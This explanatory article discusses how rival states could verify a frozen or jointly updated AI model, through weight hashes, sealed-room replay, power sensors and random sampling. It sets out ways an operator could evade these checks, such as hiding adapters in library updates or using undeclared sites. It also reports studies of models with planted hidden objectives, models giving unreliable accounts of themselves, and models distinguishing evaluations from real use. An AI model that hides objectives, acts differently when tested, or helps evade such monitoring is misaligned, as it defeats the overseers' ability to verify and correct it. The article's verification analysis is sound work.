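# Frozen weights or jointly approved updates: how rivals could agree on changes to an inspected AI model

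## Why does an agreement about an AI model have to say how the model may change?

Arms control usually depends on inspection. One side lets the other look inside a silo or a factory, and both then plan around what the inspectors saw. Rivals such as the United States and China could do the same with advanced AI. Each would let the other examine an AI model, and each would then rely on the model it had examined to behave as the examination suggested.

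An AI model is a file, and its owner can replace it overnight without moving anything a satellite could see. Altering a missile is slower and takes workshops and people. Because an inspection covers the model only as it was that day, an agreement also needs a rule for later changes. The rule could forbid any change, or it could allow changes that both sides have reviewed. No government has adopted either design, and both are inferences from proposals for verifying AI agreements and from laboratory work on models.

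### What inspectors can learn from a set of weights

The models behind today's chatbots are neural networks, which turn an input text into an output text through long chains of multiplication and addition. A network's weights, up to trillions of numbers set during training, determine how it responds. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express that once a developer releases the weights, other people can run the model, modify it or train it further.

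Training sets these numbers. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. If it gave the actual next word the probability p, its error, or loss, is −log p, which is near zero for a confident correct guess and large for a bad one. The training program then works out, for each weight w, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the loss L, and moves the weight a small step that way:

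w(new) = w(old) − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size. The program repeats this over trillions of words. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on far less data, perhaps a few thousand examples of the tone or skill the owner wants. In reinforcement learning, the owner supplies tasks and a rule for scoring the model's attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

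A developer can write down what a model should aim at and train it towards that description, but the result is a set of numbers, called weights, and nobody can tell from them whether the model adopted those aims. A reviewer can search an ordinary program for the line that sends customer data abroad, but a neural network has no such line, because each weight takes part in many unrelated behaviours and each behaviour depends on many weights. Researchers in interpretability, the study of a network's internals, can link some internal patterns to topics or habits, but they cannot yet work out from the weights everything a model will pursue. The second International AI Safety Report, a scientific review from February 2026, concluded that even developers often find it difficult to predict how models acquire new capabilities and to explain why they behave as they do, according to Computer Weekly's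 *Second ever international AI safety report published*.

So inspectors test the model, but they can try only a small fraction of the possible prompts. A prompt of only 100 tokens (the word fragments that models read), drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, can take 10^500 forms. Most of those are gibberish, but there are still more sensible ones than any inspection team could try. Models also behave differently when they can tell that someone is testing them. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the same review, lists among its critical findings that models are learning to distinguish safety evaluations from real use.

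Asking the model about itself does not solve this problem. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 22 yes/no questions about hidden objectives and trained behaviours to two versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly released model. One was the original, and the other had been fine-tuned to have a hidden objective of exploiting the biases of the automatic grader used in reinforcement learning. The paper judged both versions' reports about themselves unreliable.

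Partial analysis of a model's internals helps, within limits. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that trains a small number of a model's parameters on examples of a suspected behaviour and uses the way the model learns them as evidence that the behaviour was already there. The paper presents this only as a proof of concept and states its limits. The auditor needs examples of the unwanted behaviour beforehand, which is a problem if the concern is a behaviour nobody has thought of. The method does not reveal what triggers the behaviour, and its rates of false alarms and misses are unknown.

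An inspection produces test results and some partial readings of the model's internals, all taken from one set of weights.

### A model inspected in January and fine-tuned in March

Suppose that in January inspectors ask a model 50,000 questions, probe its internals and accept it. In March the owner fine-tunes it on 2,000 new examples, perhaps to improve its handling of a foreign tax code, and a large share of its weights change slightly.

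All 50,000 answers came from the old weights. The updated model would probably give most of the same answers, so the January work still has some value. But the inspectors cannot tell which answers have changed, or what the model now does on subjects they never asked about. If the March training taught it a new behaviour confined to one of those subjects, the inspectors could rerun the whole January list and find nothing wrong.

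*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a laboratory version of this with harmless content. The researchers made three small add-ons, each of which gave a model a hidden objective: promoting a fictional dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse, arguing for Ptolemy's epicycles from ancient Earth-centred astronomy, or advocating for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They merged each add-on into two different models. The altered models pursued their objectives on related prompts but showed no trace of them on benign control prompts. An inspector who had only the control prompts would have passed every altered model.

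The same researchers did then find the planted objectives inside the altered models. They isolated internal features that were 5.2 to 21.8 times as active on the relevant prompts as on the controls, and when they suppressed those features, the behaviour disappeared. This is encouraging for inspectors, but the team had planted the objectives itself and so knew which prompts to compare. It also needed the altered weights for the analysis, which in the example means a second inspection in March. Finally, three toy objectives in two models don't show how often an ordinary update goes wrong.

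Changes like the one in March are also significant. The second International AI Safety Report, as quoted in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026), attributes a growing share of recent improvement to techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, including refinement for specific tasks. This suggests that a rival who inspects a model only once could miss a good part of what makes it capable.

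### The freeze and the update channel

The inspected model is the exact set of weights that the other party has examined and accepted. A freeze is a rule that those weights may not change during the agreement, or during a stated period of it. Under a freeze, findings from a January inspection still describe the model in March, because the weights are the same.

A model's abilities can change even when its weights are frozen. Computer Weekly notes that part of the past year's progress came from letting models use more computing power while they work on an answer, which doesn't change the weights. Some systems also learn by storing information in a memory separate from the weights.

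An update channel is a procedure that lets a party change an inspected model after joint review. A joint review body, made up of both parties and possibly third parties, approves or refuses each request, and the approved version becomes the new inspected model. An update channel and a freeze on the weights are both narrower than a limit on training itself, such as the one Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose for a coalition led by the United States and China.

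Both designs need a way to tell whether two files are the same. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. It changes if any bit of the file changes, and it reveals nothing about the file's content. If two parties record the hash of the weights in January, they can compute it again in March and compare, without the inspecting party keeping a copy of the model. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists audit trails that are difficult to falsify, possibly with the help of cryptography, among the mechanisms for checking AI developers, and hashes are a standard part of such trails. But comparing hashes doesn't show how much the model changed, because the new hash looks equally unrelated to the old one whether the owner corrected one weight or retrained the entire model.

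That is enough for a freeze, since any change is a breach. Under an update channel, the owner has to submit something reviewers can study, and there are three plausible options.

The most literal is a weight delta, the difference, number by number, between the weights after a change and before it:

ΔW = W(March) − W(January)

Reviewers with access to the January weights can add the delta to get the March weights, so they know exactly which weights they are approving. But the delta contains one number for every weight in the model. For a trillion weights at two bytes each, it takes up about two terabytes, and it is no easier to read than the weights themselves.

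A low-rank adapter, usually shortened to LoRA, is a compact weight delta. A model's weights are stored in large tables of numbers called matrices. An adapter expresses the change to each matrix as the product of two thin matrices, ΔW = B × A, which the owner adds to a fixed base model. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, a full delta holds about 67 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the adapter holds about 262,000, or 256 times fewer. The format rules out some changes, since most deltas cannot be written as the product of two such thin matrices. An adapter can still introduce unwanted behavior, as the LoRA add-ons that promoted the dessert brand and the epicycles did.

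The owner could also submit the update dataset, meaning the examples from which it trains the change or, for reinforcement learning, the tasks and reward rules. The main advantage of a dataset is that people can read it. But the new weights also depend on the training run's settings and the order of the examples, and a reviewer who approves 2,000 examples about tax law still has to know that the owner trained on those and nothing else. Someone could check this by replay, which means rerunning the recorded computation to confirm that the declared inputs give the declared result. An agreement might well require both the dataset and the delta, so that reviewers can see the training inputs and the resulting change in the weights.

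Both designs assume that the inspected model is the one that does the work the agreement covers. The operator is the party that runs a model and the inspector is the party that checks it; in a mutual agreement, each side is both. An operator could show the inspector one model and send the real work to another without breaking a freeze or skipping a review. There are proposals for closing this gap. Dong, a scholar at Tsinghua University, writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that properly designed systems can produce tamper-evident records of which model ran and what actions it took. An article in Lawfare describes cryptographic techniques by which one party could prove to another that the correct code ran on the correct data without disclosing the data. These sources show that verifying which model ran is sound in principle. It is still an open question whether this would work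 at the scale of a frontier model, between governments that expect each other to cheat, and the case for either design depends on the answer.

### Where the talks between Washington and Beijing stand

No agreement on model weights exists, and the United States and China have announced only much looser arrangements. In September 2026 they established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares their statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where Beijing wrote "AI". Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S.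 relations* (2026). The next day Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details of their content, timing or application, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks mentions this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out. Before the summit, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The two leaders planned to meet again in Miami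 in December. Researchers have examined verification in more depth than the governments' announcements do. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum published a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*.

Shih and colleagues examine how to turn governance goals into concrete, checkable claims, and discuss three complementary ways to verify them, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They caution that these mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will need more research and testing, as well as the involvement of public authorities and industry. Their standard of a concrete, checkable claim separates a freeze from an update channel rather sharply, though applying it to weights is an inference. A freeze depends on the claim that today's weights are the inspected weights, which can be checked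 for any file the operator produces by comparing two hashes. An update channel depends on the claim that a particular change is acceptable, and comparing files cannot establish that.

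## How could a rival check that a frozen model has not been changed?

A matching hash shows that the operator still has the January file, but not that users' answers come from it. The inspector also needs a way to check that the answers leaving the data centre were produced by the file with the recorded hash.

Naci Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, drafted a system for such checks in 2026, but nobody has built all of it. Its name, the Glass Perimeter, comes from a retelling that same year and refers to the optical fibre that separates the two sides' equipment. Cankaya wrote the draft for AI agreements in general. Applying it to a freeze is an inference, though a fairly easy one, because a freeze amounts to a list of permitted models with only one entry.

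### From the recorded hash to the sealed room

For a frozen model, the check would go roughly like this:

1. On the day the inspectors accept the model, each side computes the hash of the weights on its own computer, and the parties write the result into the agreement.
2. The data centre sends its responses out over optical fibre. A splitter, which is a piece of glass with no electronics, copies the light to a small device that belongs to the inspector. The device hashes each stretch of traffic, signs the hash and sends only that home. The operator keeps the traffic itself, along with a list of which stretch belongs to which response.
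3. The inspector picks some of those hashes, at random or because something looked odd. The operator cannot know in advance which ones.
4. For each one, the operator brings the prompt, the response, the weights and a log of the settings to a sealed room inside the data centre. Computers there confirm that the weights have the January hash and that the response has the hash that the inspector's device recorded.
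5. The computers run the prompt through the weights again and compare the result with the response that left the building.
6. A signed verdict leaves the room, and nothing else does.

The operator reveals very little this way. It sees every message the inspector's device sends and can recompute each hash to check that no secrets leave with it. The inspector holds hashes made as the traffic passed, so the operator cannot later substitute a more innocent-looking response.

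Neither side has to trust the other's chips, because each has its own computers in the sealed room and both sides' computers must give the same verdict. This matters because rivals would probably never agree that a processor is free of hidden functions. The heavy computation can even run on a machine that the inspector distrusts. A much simpler device sends that machine the prompt but withholds the recorded response, so a rigged machine couldn't fake a match by copying it.

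A small update like the one in March would leave most answers unchanged, so replaying the text alone would usually find no difference. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) suggests that the operator also record a hash of some intermediate values from the computation, such as the model's internal state at its last layer and last token. Almost any change to the weights would alter those values. An operator could try to fake the hash by running the frozen model alongside the altered one and recording the frozen model's values. The operator would still fail the check on any sampled response where the two models wrote different text, and those are the responses the inspector cares about.

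### How much cheating can random checks miss?

Suppose that a share p of all responses comes from altered weights, and that the inspector replays n responses chosen at random. Each check has a probability of 1 − p of landing on an honest response, so all n checks come back clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest share that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean result, the inspector solves:

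(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After 300 checks without a failure, the inspector can be 95% confident that the share of altered responses is below about 1%. After 10,000, the limit falls to 0.03%. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the total number of responses, so a large data centre needs no more checks than a small one.

This limits the computing needed. Cankaya works through a case with 3,200 replayed texts of 6,000 tokens each, from a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. That sample would have a 96% chance of catching an operator that misreports one response in a thousand. He estimates that about three ordinary server processors could do the arithmetic within a day, or about thirty with the overhead of imitating a specialised chip. Larger samples of longer texts could take thousands of processors.

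For a service that sends out a billion responses a day, 0.03% is still 300,000 responses, and the operator chooses which ones. It could reserve the altered model for a few hundred engineers who work on cyberattacks and give everyone else the inspected one.

Random checks work well against steady cheating but badly against a single burst. If the operator altered 1,000 of its billion responses every day, 10,000 daily checks would have about a 1% chance of catching it on any given day, but about a 97% chance over a year. Cankaya designed the system against what cryptographers call a covert adversary, a party that cheats only when it expects to stay undetected. A government about to abandon the agreement anyway doesn't fit that description, so sampling would do little to deter it.

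### Can a computer repeat an answer exactly?

Replay requires the same computation to give the same result twice, but large AI models often seem to give different results. The cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. For example, a machine that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

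A GPU, the kind of chip that runs most large models, splits long sums into pieces, and how it splits them depends partly on how many requests it is processing together (the batch size). The same sum can therefore come out slightly different. That can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, after which the texts diverge. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) cites a measurement by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different answers with the setting that adds random variation at zero. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens.

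An inspector could accept near matches, but exact matches are much more useful for checking a freeze, because a lightly fine-tuned model might well produce near matches too.

Cankaya tested whether ordinary software can deliver them. He ran unmodified versions of vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, two widely used programs for running models, on rented NVIDIA GPUs. Repeated runs agreed to the last bit as long as the chip type, software versions, number format, division of work between chips and batch size stayed the same. It didn't matter which individual card did the work or what the other requests in the batch contained. Some models with weights compressed to integers were exceptions, because the software added up parts of a sum in whatever order they arrived. Switching to a different routine fixed one such case. Of the conditions that must stay the same, only the batch size changes from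 moment to moment, so the operator would have to log one extra number per step.

The inspector may not own the operator's type of chip, so Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor. On a 4,000-token text, it exactly reproduced all 71 million intermediate numbers in one block of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) independently reproduced GPU matrix multiplication exactly, which makes up most of a model's computation.

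This is good evidence that exact replay is possible, but the method isn't ready for frontier models. Cankaya confirmed his emulator on a complete model only for short texts on one type of GPU. It doesn't yet handle the mixture-of-experts design that most frontier models use, in which each token passes through only part of the network, though he expects the extension to be straightforward. On NVIDIA's H100 it failed for some very short texts, where NVIDIA's library switched to a proprietary routine. He tested only NVIDIA hardware, so inspectors at a Chinese data centre that runs on Huawei chips would presumably have to redo this work.

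Inference software has become more repeatable. Cankaya notes that routines giving the same result at any batch size used to reduce a system's throughput by about 20%, but DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, claims minimal overhead for those in its V4 models. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that fixes the exact driver and library versions and then verifies an answer by comparing bytes.

Cryptography might eventually make the replay unnecessary. *Sable* (2026) describes a way to prove mathematically that a language model's computation gave a particular result, bit for bit. A proof for a 64-layer model and 4,096 tokens took 106 seconds, so one set-up could produce about 800 proofs a day. That is enough to reduce the undetected share to below 0.4%, if the operator cannot choose which responses it must prove.

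### The objection from software updates

One critic of Cankaya's draft argued that exact repetition depends on the framework, the mathematical libraries, the compiler and each custom routine. An update to any of them can silently break it, and data centres install updates all the time. The operator would have to freeze its software along with its weights, or keep retesting it for as long as the agreement lasts. The critic expected this burden to drive serious work onto unmonitored hardware.

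Cankaya replied that identical results under fixed conditions are already normal for inference. In his tests, only one kind of operation made results differ, and developers have their own reasons to avoid it because repeatable computation makes training more stable. The critic agreed about inference but not about training. Being able to replay training matters more for an update channel than for a freeze.

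The measurements support some of what each of them said. When Cankaya moved a model from version 11.8 of CUDA, NVIDIA's basic software for its GPUs, to version 12.1, the model's internal values shifted by 1 to 5%. Moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on the chip he tested. So an update can change the values, but rerunning the model on the same version still reproduces them. The sealed room would have to keep every version for as long as the inspector might ask about responses produced with it. That sounds tedious for a large data centre, but probably manageable.

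Software updates pose a further problem that neither of them raised, because they can change the model's behaviour. If the operator hid a low-rank adapter inside a supposed library update, a replay with the frozen weights and the new library would match the responses perfectly. A freeze that covered only the weights would therefore be easy to evade. Inspectors would have to examine each new version of the software or replay the responses on their own emulator.

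### Looking for signs of training

Fine-tuning a model requires training it, so inspectors could also watch the declared chips for signs of training. If the agreement lets the operator train other models on those chips, this isn't a breach in itself, but inspectors can use the signs to decide where to look.

One idea from online discussions of verification is to confirm that the registered weights are in the memory of every chip, which would leave too little room for training. Training needs much more memory than running the model because, for each weight, the chip also has to store the direction of the next training step and running averages of earlier steps. With common settings, training takes about 16 bytes per weight, compared with 2 for running the model.

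*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes a mechanism that might work for this. The GPU stores a known block of data in its fast memory and must respond to queries about it at unpredictable moments. If the operator had moved the block elsewhere, the responses would come too late. This memory check might rule out full retraining and still leave room for a low-rank adapter, which is again the weak point for a freeze. Training an adapter requires the extra numbers only for the adapter itself, and the registered weights serve as its base.

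Large training runs also need chips to exchange a lot of data. MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that if the links between groups of chips are slow enough, those groups can't be combined for one large run, whatever the operator declares. But fine-tuning on 2,000 examples could probably be done within a single group, so slow links wouldn't prevent it.

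Power consumption looks more promising for small changes. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cable of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded the current while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. A classifier told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, even on models it had not seen. The most recognisable part of training was the weight update, which appears as a brief dip in power.

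The researchers then disguised the training. The best disguise mixed small adapter updates with decoy inference, and a classifier that had not been trained on this trick caught it only 48 to 88% of the time. Adding a rule to detect the power dip raised this to at least 98%. But the researchers designed the rule after seeing the trick, and a government would have time to look for another trick.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, fitted a detector only to recordings of the operator's declared work, so that it flags anything that looks different. On a held-out day, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The test used a single chip and a model of 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the largest models, and did not include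 the adapter disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp had the most trouble with.

The method also depends on initial recordings that contain no undeclared training. When Kimpson added 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold, the detector completely missed one kind of hidden training, and its behaviour on declared work showed no sign of the failure. An inspector would have to control the recording session closely and test the detector from time to time with training that resembles declared work.

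GPUs also report their own power use, temperature and data traffic. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses nine such readings to detect training without slowing the GPUs. The readings are less useful between rivals because, as Gargiulo and Kulp point out, the operator controls the software that reads them, and that software could report false values.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how much computation, rather than what kind, an operator could hide under a given power reading. Kimpson reports that the limit on hidden computation becomes much tighter once the inspector can also re-run the declared work, which is a reason to combine power sensors with replay.

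### Chips, sensors and people

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, sorts the options into six layers. Each could in principle verify an agreement without the others, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. The middle column below applies the layers to a freeze.

| Layer | What it could reveal about a frozen model | State of development |
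|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Which weights the chip loaded | On sale, but probably open to hacking |
| Network taps | Traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | The strongest versions require redesigned hardware |
| Power and other physical sensors, combined with replay | Hidden training, or responses from other weights | Laboratory tests, the power tests on single chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | A swap that an employee knows about | Ready to use, with uncertain results |
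| Interviews with staff | Accounts that contradict each other | Ready to use, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Plans, messages and hidden sites | In use by governments already, but hard for third parties to verify |

The most direct check would be at the chip layer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that current hardware can sign a record of the software it loaded at launch, and that an outside party can trace the signature to the manufacturer. That software could then hash the weights before using them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes receipts that would show whether a deployed model is one that has passed an evaluation. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has already used security features of this type in a pilot of confidential model evaluations.

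But a Chinese inspector would have to trust a signature that traces back to NVIDIA, an American company. Baker and colleagues also doubt that today's chips could resist a determined state. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technology that became known in 2024, and they calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion. External devices are easier to add to existing data centres, which is largely why Cankaya's draft relies on them.

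### One accepted hash, and what complicates it

If inspectors can reliably replay the model's responses by rerunning the same inputs on the accepted weights, a freeze is a simple rule to apply, because any response those weights can't reproduce counts against the operator. If the rivals allow jointly approved updates, reviewers have to judge each change, and the inspector also has to know which version was in force when a response left the facility.

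The first complication is that operators often compress a model by converting its weights to a shorter number format, say from 16 bits to 8 or 4, so that it runs faster on fewer chips. The converted file has a different hash, and Cankaya found that the number format affected the outputs about as much as anything else he varied. The parties could register every format on the first day and inspect each one separately, or agree on a conversion procedure that the inspector can repeat. Otherwise, an honest operator would breach the freeze by compressing its model.

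Hardware faults can also make a replay fail when nobody has cheated. For example, a stray particle can flip a bit in memory. Suppose that one response in 100,000 fails because of such faults. With 10,000 checks a day, the inspector would see a failure about every ten days. If the parties agreed to tolerate that rate, an operator producing a billion responses a day could hide about 10,000 altered ones among the tolerated failures. The parties would have to measure the real fault rate before setting a sensible limit, and an operator might have an incentive to make its hardware look unreliable.

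Power sensors could produce many more false alarms. Kimpson's test of one chip produced one in 8.8 hours. That is too few to estimate a rate, but if every chip in a 100,000-chip data centre behaved the same way, inspectors would get more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. An alarm from his detector also means only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be an honest mistake. He compares it to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but doesn't by itself establish a violation.

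A critic of Cankaya's draft argued that an operator could cheat without evading the checks, by staying within the normal level of noise and waiting for inspectors to get so used to false alarms that they ignore anomalies. The critic was thinking mainly of AI programs that would judge whether a use of a model is allowed. The objection is weaker for a freeze, because a freeze doesn't need such judgements and replay gives a clear pass or fail, but it applies in full to the power sensors.

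For unclear findings, Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly serious responses. The inspector could ask for clarification, investigate a specific site, demand more intrusive checks, or call for a temporary shutdown of the chips in question. They also discuss how to tell whether a cloud customer, the company or its government is to blame. They would oblige companies and host governments to report violations on their own premises or territory. Suspicion would then fall on the culprit if a party reported promptly, and on that party if it stayed silent. This seems more useful against rogue customers than against a state programme, where the government that should report the violation is the one cheating.

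None of the devices can detect a data centre that the inspector doesn't know about. An operator could copy the frozen weights to a hidden site, fine-tune them and use the result there, while the declared site passes every check. Baker and colleagues propose tracking AI chips from the factory to their destruction, supported by inspections, satellite images and intelligence. But they designed their scheme for projects that use thousands of chips for months. Fine-tuning a model or running it for a few hundred specialists takes far less, although serving millions of people from a hidden site would be much harder. The personnel layers are also weaker at that scale. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, any of whom might talk, but a secret fine-tuning project might need only a handful of people.

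## What does a party lose by freezing its model, and who loses most?

Even an operator that never cheats loses by freezing its model, because other developers keep improving theirs. How much it loses depends mainly on which other developers have also frozen their models. It also can't repair the model while it is frozen, which would be a loss even without competition.

### How far the frontier moves in a year

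Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of dozens of benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

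A party that freezes its model for a year therefore gives up roughly the gain between two OpenAI models, o3, which scored 147.1 in April 2025, and GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7 a year later. Epoch's uncertainty ranges for these scores are about three and six points wide, so the real gain could be a few points larger or smaller.

A frozen model would lose first place long before the year was over. Epoch AI's data list 12 models that took the lead from September 2024 onwards and had lost it by June 2026. Judging by their release dates, they led for a median of 52 days. Leads used to last longer. GPT-4 led for almost a year from March 2023, a record according to the July issue of *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

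Newer figures don't change the picture much. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, at 166, about four points above GPT-5.5 Pro's April score and slightly below the trend. Epoch re-estimates old scores as new results arrive, however, which can shift them by a point or so. On a separate index run by Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

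It is hard to say how much practical difference an index point makes. Fable 5.2 came out about ten weeks after Fable 5.1 and raised the score on one programming benchmark from 56.3% to 69.9% (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*). On the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects, the score rose from 17.9% to 41.3% (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2*). Anthropic chose which benchmarks to publish, so these may be flattering examples. The AI commentator Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thinks the new model is not appreciably better than Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, for most everyday purposes. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on Epoch's own work tasks, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's index.

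An ordinary office user would probably lose little from a year's freeze. Those using the model for long, difficult tasks such as scientific research or cyber operations would lose much more, and these are also the tasks that rival governments worry about.

Newer models can be cheaper as well as better. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of multistep professional work at less than a third of the cost. The owner of a frozen model would miss such savings. A party that is short of chips, as China is under American export controls, would lose more, because a more efficient model lets it do more work on the hardware it has.

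### If only the leader freezes

All 13 models that led Epoch's index between September 2024 and June 2026 came from American companies, so the United States leads for now. If only the United States froze its models, how soon would Chinese developers overtake it?

Past releases give a rough idea of how quickly a frozen model falls behind. If the United States had frozen its frontier at o3 in April 2025 and Chinese developers had advanced exactly as they did, China would have taken the lead more than nine months later. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in January 2026, was the first Chinese model to outscore o3 in Epoch's data. The best Chinese model would have been about four points ahead of o3 after a year and ten points ahead after fifteen months, with Moonshot's Kimi K3.

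The American lead may be shorter now. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts it at about seven months and attributes it to a tenfold advantage in computing power. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

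Epoch AI has a lower figure for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Since January 2026 the best of these, which are mostly Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, with a gap of 8 points. A rival improving at the average rate of 14 points a year would need nearly seven months to gain those 8 points. The four-month lag is probably shorter because the frontier rose unusually fast that winter, by about 11 points between October 2025 and April 2026.

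Other measurements also suggest that four months is a low estimate. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months as of October 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that faults at the companies hosting the open models may have lowered those models' scores on the private benchmarks.

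If the leader starts m months ahead and freezes for t months, and the rival keeps improving at 14 points a year, the rival ends up ahead by:

14 × (t − m) / 12 points

For a one-year freeze, the formula gives a loss of about 6 points if the lead was seven months and about 9 if it was four. This probably overstates the loss somewhat, because followers learn from the leader, for example through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI strengthened its protections against distillation for its newest models. Chinese developers could still distil a frozen American model, but they would gain less from it as they approached its level.

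### If both rivals freeze and outsiders do not

Once China has also frozen its models, the four-month lag no longer describes the competition, because the Chinese developers behind it have stopped too. In Epoch's data on models released up to July 2026, the best from outside the United States and China is the French model Mistral Medium 3.5, with 142.5 points in April 2026. The American frontier had reached that level 16 months earlier, with o1 in December 2024.

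Mistral's flagship had gained about 7 points over the preceding year. At that rate, it would take more than two and a half years to reach GPT-5.5 Pro's score, though it would take only about 16 months at the frontier's usual rate. Scher and colleagues' estimate falls between these figures: they expected the nearest outsider to overtake the United States and China "a couple of years" into a freeze.

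But outsiders could start from Kimi K3 instead of their own models, since anyone can download it and train it further. It scored 157.3 in July 2026, and the frontier had passed that score in March, so a French or Emirati laboratory using it would start only about four months behind. The laboratory would then have to make progress with far fewer chips and without new open models from China. Four months is therefore the shortest plausible time for outsiders to catch up, and a couple of years seems more likely.

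The two rivals would lose the same amount to outsiders but might not mind it equally. If the outsider were a European company, Washington would probably mind less than Beijing would. Scher and colleagues think the two powers together could bring nearly every other state into an agreement by offering security and access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, by imposing sanctions, but this is an untested political judgement.

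### If everyone freezes

In a worldwide freeze, no party overtakes another. Everyone loses the benefits that another 14 points of improvement a year would have brought, for example in medicine or software, though developers can still make some gains by improving the tools and memory around a fixed model. No source gives a reliable estimate of the net loss.

A freeze keeps the ranking as it was on the first day. China gives up its chance to catch up, and the United States gives up its chance to pull further ahead. Which loses more depends on whether the gap would otherwise have narrowed or widened. Epoch AI found that the lag of open-weight models grew slightly between October 2025 and May 2026. If that continued, China would be giving up less than it appears to, but one small change over seven months is weak evidence of a trend.

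### Faults that the owner cannot repair

A frozen model also goes out of date. *Nvidia's Open Salvo, OpenAI's Amazon Deal, Grok Cuts Video Prices* reports that the general training data for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super end in June 2025 and the fine-tuning data end in February 2026. If NVIDIA froze this model for a year from December 2026, most of its knowledge would be at least two and a half years old by December 2027. This is more a nuisance than a danger, since the owner can have the model read recent documents before it answers.

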